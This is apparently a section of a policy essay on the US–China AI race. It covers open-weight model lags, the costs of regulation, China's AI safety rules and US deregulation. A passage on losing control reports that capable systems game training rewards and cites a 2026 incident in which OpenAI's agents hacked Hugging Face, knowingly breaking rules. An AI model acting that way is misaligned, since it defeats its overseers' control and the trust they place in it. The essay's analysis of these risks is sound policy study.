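More recent estimates measure the lead in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) was already using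 the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, and the lag counted from that date was 52 days.

Other estimates cover different abilities. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index and tracks hacking ability in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with those on eight whose questions are private.

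| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
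| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores flatter open-weight models, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

These figures are only a proxy for the gap between the two countries, which works because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. China leads among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. The figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Those models could matter a great deal to someone who expects AI to take over AI research, because that research would happen inside the companies.

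The United States has therefore kept a lead, but Chinese developers have generally matched a given level of capability within two to ten months, depending on the test. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. The lag may widen again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users.

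A three-month lead is small by Aschenbrenner's own standard. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin and a two-year lead would make the transition manageable. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thinks might be necessary is twice as long as the current lead. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States has not yet secured its laboratories against theft, and that unreleased models may be further ahead. Both points are reasonable, but they only suggest that the United States might one day have a larger lead than the one measured so far.

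### Whether the prize is decisive

A short lead would still matter a great deal if the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could. Supporters of racing seem to assume that AI progress has some level that gives a country a decisive advantage over every rival below it, even one only a level behind. Progress may be smoother. If the levels were numbered, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a lead of a few months may amount to only a level or two.

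The coalition's advantage in the Gulf War came from a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, so the comparison supports Aschenbrenner's argument only if AI can turn a lead of months or a few years into decades of progress in weapons. That would require AI to speed up factories and robots as well as research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Ding and Dafoe suggesting that countries were slow to turn earlier general-purpose technologies into military dominance, partly because they still needed large numbers of weapons.

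Rivals can also shorten the lead by training a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the better model's weights. Security specialists rate AI companies' defences on a five-level scale, and only defences at the highest level would stop a determined attack by a major state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at level two or three and do not expect this to be fixed quickly. A rival facing defeat might also sabotage or bomb data centres.

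Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a risk, and warns that China could steal the main algorithms or the finished weights and then start its own intelligence explosion, the rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. He concludes that the United States must lock down its laboratories, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a decisive lead may be out of reach.

The disagreement depends mostly on how progress compounds. If each improvement takes more work than the last, followers catch up easily, because copying takes less work than discovery. If AI systems keep finding better algorithms without diminishing returns, a small lead could grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question. The lags in the table do not settle it, since they come from a period when people still directed most AI research.

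### What safety rules cost

A delay matters more when the lead is short. Three months of compulsory testing would use up a three-month lead but only an eighth of a two-year lead. Abiri argues, however, that good rules need not slow developers down, and that some speed them up.

The evidence comes mostly from other industries. After Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and work to fixed deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. In Britain, financial companies that tested products in a "sandbox", a trial scheme supervised by the regulator, received authorisation 40% faster than usual. These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that regulation takes no time. A review of 9.9 months would be longer than almost every lag in the table. Abiri also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after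 the 2008 financial crisis, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

The evidence described as specific to AI is thinner. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from reduced by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use. This is the company's account of its own programme, and the standards concern record-keeping more than dangerous capabilities. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

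The most direct measurement of regulatory delay comes from China. Its 2023 rules required a security assessment before companies could offer generative AI to the public, and Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval, twice as long as the gap Raschka measured. The process then sped up. Eleven companies had completed their filings within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Because the assessment also covers political content, it is an imperfect guide to how much testing for accidents or misuse would delay a release.

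None of the studies Abiri cites on this point measures how much a safety rule costs or delays a frontier developer in the United States or Europe. The opposing evidence Abiri discusses does not measure this either. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation warned that the EU AI Act would add substantial overhead to all AI spending, but this was a forecast made three years before the Act entered into force. The premise that safety rules seriously delay the companies at the centre of the race therefore remains largely untested.

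A rule's effect on a lead also depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. A month of testing before each public release delays every release by a month, but research can continue in the meantime. A rule that diverts staff or compute from research has a cumulative effect. If it slowed the leader by a tenth while the rival continued at full speed, a three-month lead would be gone in 30 months. The lead would last longer if the rival depended partly on copying the leader, because the rival would then slow down too.

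### Whether speed brings security

A country that reaches a dangerous capability first may gain time to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before an enemy has the tools to exploit them. But this head start is short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Four months earlier, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued that progress in open-weight models had overtaken the debate about Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies had just warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities in responsible hands.

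Abiri argues that in these conditions, deregulation removes the defences a country needs most, such as labels that show where a video came from, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. The argument is persuasive for rules that protect people from many possible attackers, but less so for rules that mainly delay the leader's own access to a defensive tool.

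The stakes are higher for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI.

The United States could draw China into a race and then be overtaken. Aschenbrenner's essay explains how this might happen. The largest AI data centres will need enormous amounts of power, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China also stole the best algorithms, it might build faster than the United States.

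War becomes more likely when neither side can judge the other's strength. Governments cannot count AI capability as they can missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this, and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start.

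Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AI carries the danger of losing control of the technology itself. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that seems to match what they want, and a capable system may find another way to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in this way. A race leaves less time to solve this problem. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Testing is also much less useful in a race, because finding a danger helps only if the developer is able to stop.

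Aschenbrenner would accept most of this as a description of a close race, and would answer that the United States should therefore get further ahead. But China can respond. An American effort to extend a three-month lead to two years would look to the Chinese government much like an attempt to win outright.

### Whether leaders spend their lead on caution

A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and the record so far is not encouraging. In 2023, when OpenAI was widely seen as the front-runner, it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year and, according to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, never kept the promise. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, but that is different from slowing down.

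Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the government will want an international safety regime once it has won the AI race, but Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

The Cold War offers a more hopeful precedent. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think a country that solved part of the alignment problem would have the same reason to share its solution. The leader would give up little of its advantage by sharing, provided the safety method did not also make the rival's systems more powerful.

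Competition between a country's own companies makes it harder for the country to use its lead to slow down for safety. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index. Willison noted that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53. When a country's leading companies are this close, it can use its lead this way only if they all slow down together, which would probably take a law or an agreement between them. People who cite the race with other countries usually do so to oppose such a law.

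### If only one side holds back

Supporters of a national lead have a serious reply to all of this. If the United States slows down alone, it may hand the frontier to a developer that takes fewer precautions. Even the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to argue against racing make one-sided restraint the worst result for the country that tries it:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after counting the added dangers |
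|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the last column, racing is still the better response whatever the rival does, so counting the dangers does not by itself remove the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. Suppose the rival would race with a probability of 90% if the country raced, but only 40% if it held back. With the payoffs in the last column, holding back would be worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.3. With these payoffs, holding back is better if it lowers the chance that the rival races by more than 33 percentage points. With the supporters' payoffs, racing would still be better in this example, by 2.2 to 1.8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the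 example shows that the two sides need to settle how bad a mutual race would be and how strongly each country reacts to the other.

There is some evidence that a less careful developer could take the lead. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind the American leaders in hacking and biology when the nonprofit SaferAI tested it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the potentially harmful tasks in those fields. But Z.ai released it while the United States was ahead, so an American lead delays such models by a few months but does not prevent them.

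Chinese developers also differ in how careful they are. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability, according to the company's launch post, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot was trying to catch up with the American companies at the time, and under the race models we would expect a developer that is behind to cut corners.

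## What China is pursuing, and how it treats AI safety

People who argue that the United States should race usually assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. If they are right, American restraint could give China the lead, but if they are wrong, the United States can be more cautious than the race models suggest, and American haste might push China into a race it had not planned to join. The evidence about the Chinese state differs from the evidence about Chinese companies, and some of it changed during 2026.

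### Where the race story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in the book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the race began as a story and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that almost nobody outside the West describes AI as a contest for lasting world dominance. The chapter concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Many of those actors benefit from the story through investment, influence or lighter regulation.

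Transformer traces American fear about Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council announced that the country would become a world leader in AI by 2030. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that this goal still comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One of the officials later decided that this was a sales pitch.

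People who profit from a claim may still be right. The sources that support Ó hÉigeartaigh are also less independent than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both. Ó hÉigeartaigh also doesn't reject the whole strategic argument. In a chapter extract that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might one day let a leader make its advantage permanent. The dispute is over whether China is competing for a permanent advantage.

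### The aims of the state

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning commission compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries could use at once. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something much more modest than an American engineer means by "AGI".

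The government's actions mostly fit these words. It has not gathered the country's compute into one programme, which according to Transformer any serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a government intent on widespread domestic use of AI that it can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

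There is evidence on the other side. Amadori and colleagues report that the Chinese government has announced a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. It has also reportedly warned leading AI specialists against travelling to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or be used as bargaining chips. Both measures show how much AI matters to the state, but a government seeking only better factories and a larger share of world markets would also subsidise robots and protect trade secrets.

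The spending on robots is hard to interpret, because a programme to build AGI through robotics would look like industrial policy in a government budget. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that true AGI must have a body and learn by interacting with the physical world.

Published plans also would not reveal a secret project. Rendall and colleagues answer that China shows neither the secrecy nor the technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. This makes a hidden national race to superintelligence unlikely, though it cannot rule out a small one.

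### The aims of the companies

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a step towards superintelligence. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) gives a full translation of the speech, in which Wu described three stages:

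- AI learns from the written record of human knowledge and acquires general abilities.
- It acts in the world by using software tools, writing code and operating devices. Wu placed the technology of 2025 at this stage.
- It improves itself. Models learn from raw data about the physical world, build their own training systems and redesign their own architecture.

Wu expected progress to accelerate beyond anything people could imagine once AI had completed the third stage. This closely resembles the intelligence explosion that American supporters of racing expect, but Wu drew a commercial conclusion from it, predicting that five or six giant cloud platforms would serve the whole world. The speech was about cloud computing, not military power or beating the United States. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan ($52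 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and more later. Wu also asked how people would coexist with a superintelligence, and answered that it would make them far more productive, but did not discuss losing control of it.

*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), by an observer who watched Wu's speech, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. But Wu was addressing Alibaba's customers, who would have good reason to buy more cloud computing if they expected self-improving AI.

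A company's spending shows its intentions better than its speeches do. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. When Transformer compared the two industries in 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

However, Chinese companies may be spending less because they have to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their focus on goals other than AGI to both industry constraints and government policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that staking everything on scale would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their budgets are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with more chips.

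These companies also have strong reasons to hurry that do not depend on the government. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, and Lin calls the competition among them brutal. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that a growing number of Chinese developers can match DeepSeek's advances. The state newspaper also tracks the performance gap with the United States, which it puts at about 3%, the smallest on record. In the formal models, adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in 2025 that the real race to AGI was between American companies, but Chinese companies could start another race without instruction from Beijing.

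In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026), who writes about AI safety in China, reports that by November 2026 the heads of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may be preparing for a very capable tool rather than a system that could escape their control.

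The claim that China is not racing has held up better for the state than for its companies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China was racing, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

### How the binding rules work

China regulates which AI products companies can release. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that many observers call the country's approach to regulation "vertical" because the government writes separate rules for particular technologies. The EU's approach is "horizontal", with one law for AI in general. The main Chinese regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online censorship.

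The generative AI rules of August 2023 apply to services for the public that could influence opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The developer first tests its own model, then sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China the results, the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data. Officials also test the model before the national administration decides whether to register it. A company that builds an app on a registered model goes through a simpler procedure.

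A 2024 technical standard sets out what developers should test. It lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers them. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge applications, so developers have little choice about following it.

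The list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. It does not include helping someone build a biological weapon or losing control of an AI system.

The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore let an unregistered model improve its successors internally, and an intelligence explosion would begin with this kind of internal use. But the Chinese government can already keep a public model off the market until it passes a test, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new system.

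### The widening to other risks

China's official guidance covers much more than its binding rules. A national standards committee published the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and the government released an updated version in September 2025. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the framework stresses trusted use of AI and the prevention of autonomous behaviour that could rival human control. The update also discusses the misuse of AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by a system's intelligence, the setting it is used in and the scale of use.

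In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules to address psychological harm from AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. These provisions have little to do with political content, which suggests that Chinese regulators can also act on harm to individuals.

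China took further steps in 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on a state-led test for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). ChinaTechNews describes rules meant to leave decisions about an AI agent's actions with its user.

*China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) analyses an opinion on liability from the Supreme People's Court. For generative AI that runs only as software, a victim must prove both harm and fault by the provider. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its users. The court sets a stricter standard for AI with a physical body. Like the penalty Tan proposed to slow a race, fault-based liability falls only on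 the company at fault.

In November, officials announced plans for AI safety standards covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that some describe them as among the most comprehensive protections anywhere against AI escaping human control, but the reports give no timetable. If the standards do cover development, they could close the gap left by the exemption for internal models. Officials also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The government has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023.

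| Measure | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding for public services | Content, training data and users' rights |
| Technical standard for generative AI, 2024 | Voluntary, but officials use it in reviews | 31 risks, mostly from what a model says |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2025 | Guidance | A wide range, including weapons and loss of control |
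| Draft rules on humanlike AI, December 2025 | None until issued in final form | Emotional dependence and self-harm |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, 2026 | Guides the courts | Who pays for harm |
| Standards announced in November 2026 | Planned | Safety from development to deployment |

### What developers test for

The registration test covers neither weapons nor loss of control, so testing for catastrophic risk depends largely on developers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Practice is uneven. As noted earlier, Moonshot took precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lacked refusals.

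The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most systematic public testing in China. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks, and tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The framework has two thresholds, a yellow line for early warning and a red line that no model should cross. None of the tested models crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

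These tests show that Chinese researchers take catastrophic risks seriously and know how to look for them. But no binding rule requires a developer to hold back a model that crosses one of these lines. The tests took place more than a year before laboratory heads began talking openly about models that train themselves.

### How the race looks from China

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that when governments treat AI as a race to win, both countries face the wrong incentives. Speed becomes the priority, developers disclose less, and sharing information about dangers becomes politically sensitive. Each side then duplicates the other's safety work and misses risks that the other has found.

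Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, heard a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the United States published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening words about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes how American rhetoric could weaken precautions in China even if Beijing never decided to race.

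Xiao also warns that mistrust leads policymakers to see even precautionary measures as strategic moves and well-meant offers of cooperation as part of the competition. This mistrust could make an accident especially dangerous. If an AI system failed and damaged another country's computers, that country's government might mistake the failure for an attack and have very little time to find out that it was an accident.

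American policy gives Chinese officials some reason to suspect that safety proposals are a means of containing China. The United States restricts exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped found China's main AI safety network. The international network of AI safety institutes has also left out Chinese institutions. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China safety terms once it had lost the race would also look like containment to Chinese officials. Even a fair agreement to pause AI development would keep China in second place while the pause lasted.

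ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese officials regard closed American models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a risk to national security. Chinese developers use the same worry to promote their open-weight models, partly by arguing that defenders can inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). When China calls for AI safety, it may therefore be seeking protection from the United States.

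### Whether Beijing means what it says

Some Western sceptics think China talks about AI safety to look responsible or to slow the United States down. Doug Kelly, who heads an advocacy group that Meta funds, has accused Chinese propagandists of trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Others suspect that "safety" is a polite word for censorship. This is easy to believe because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the registration test puts political content first.

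China's AI safety network includes two agencies with direct government ties. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) points out that these ties give the network's researchers influence at home but make foreign colleagues wonder whether they are hearing independent analysis or a state message.

The strongest evidence of a real change in official thinking is a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose goals depart from what people expect and which endangers humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication, jacquesthibs reports. The journal is written mainly for party members, so the warning is harder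 to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech at an international summit. But it came four days before President Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. The article also did not call for slowing AI development.

The desire for political control and the fear of losing control of AI may reinforce each other. A government that wants to monitor and steer every use of AI has reason to fear a system that nobody can steer. Beijing's censorship therefore does not prove that its concern about losing control of AI is insincere, although it may lead regulators to spend their effort on the wrong tests.

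Decisions that require Beijing to sacrifice something would be better evidence of its motives than statements. If it only wanted to look responsible, we would expect it to keep its strongest safety language in guidance and speeches. If it mainly cared about censorship, new binding tests would keep focusing on what models say. If it feared catastrophe, it would delay a leading Chinese model that could help someone build a weapon, even if the model's political answers were faultless and an American rival was about to release something better. It would also inspect models that companies use only internally and let outsiders examine its test methods. The standards announced in November 2026 could provide such evidence if they bind developers and a failed test can stop a release.

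## How the race argument shapes AI regulation in the United States

Many American politicians already use the race argument against safety rules at home, even though it is unclear what China is aiming for. President Trump has used it to justify repealing national safety requirements and attacking state ones. It has been less effective in Congress, which twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025. In 2026, some politicians who had made the argument proposed new safety requirements because of evidence that American models could themselves be dangerous. They usually still presented these proposals as a way to support American leadership.

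### The Biden order and its replacement

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, which ended these reporting requirements.

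Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", but it does not name China or any other rival. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever was, or might be, an obstacle to dominance. Where a change could not be made immediately, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. The order did not require officials to show that a precaution had slowed an American company or helped a Chinese one before removing it.

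The order also called for a national strategy, and in July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the title "Winning the Race". The plan compares AI to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It names China where it calls for the government to do more, but not in its introduction or its chapter on red tape. The White House's online summary of the plan says American energy capacity has stagnated while China "has rapidly built out their grid". The plan also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

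The plan weakened some protections. It told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden for undue burdens on AI innovation. It proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. It called for agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules, although it accepted that states may pass "prudent laws".

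Other safety work survived because it served national security. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, includes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI models, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. According to Baker Botts' *President Releases America's AI Action Plan*, the plan also called for federal testing of frontier models for risks from hacking, weapons and foreign influence, and for federally funded institutions to screen synthetic DNA orders more strictly. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that the administration was considering new security regulations even as it promised to regulate lightly. However, the testing was a task for government and did not replace the reporting duty that Trump had revoked.

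### The failed ban on state AI laws

Because the United States has so little national AI law, most of its binding AI rules come from the states. Congress can override state rules by passing a national law, which is called federal preemption. In 2025 House Republicans attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models and automated decision systems, but it exempted laws that made AI easier to use.

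The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* gives the supporters' case for a single national framework. It argues that companies can spend more on research if they do not have to deal with different state rules, which helps the United States stay competitive, "especially against countries such as China". Critics replied that Congress was slow to pass its own AI laws, so consumers might lose state protection and get nothing in return. The moratorium did little to address this concern, because it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) puts it in *Congress Should Do Something*.

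Supporters tied the ban on state AI laws to states' federal broadband money and later offered to shorten it to five years, according to *Trump's AI strategy trades guardrails for growth in race against China*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Republicans tried again that autumn in the annual defence bill but gave up, according to the headline of *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) mentions criticism from both parties and resistance from some governors.

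### The order against state laws

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", again without naming them. To win, according to the order, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order also makes three complaints about state laws, and only the first has much to do with speed: that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, that some laws force ideological bias on models, and that some reach beyond the state's own borders.

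A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure:

- A Justice Department task force has the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list can lose part of their federal broadband money.
- Agencies may make other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

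The main threat to safety is the possible loss of disclosure requirements. California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Commerce Department's list must include any law that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, and companies could claim this about many reporting requirements.

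Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* notes that a draft of the order leaked in November had no exceptions. The signed order makes exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI, but these apply only to the legislation it asks White House advisers to draft and do not bind the task force.

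The order did not stop the states. California's law was in force by early 2026, and later that year Illinois passed its own frontier safety law, which requires audits. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national standard, this time emphasizing that AI development crosses state lines. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Someone who accepts this argument about who should regulate could still want strict federal rules.

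### Alarm over American models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities far beyond those of earlier models. Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, describes a remarkable change in the administration's attitude afterwards. Officials who had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security began to speak of balancing innovation and safety. Some considered a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

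At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which developers let the government test frontier models before release. The National Security Agency leads the tests of hacking ability. On 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public altogether. The department used export controls, which normally limit sales to other countries and which Congress did not write for AI. Seventeen months earlier, the same administration had revoked a duty to report safety tests.

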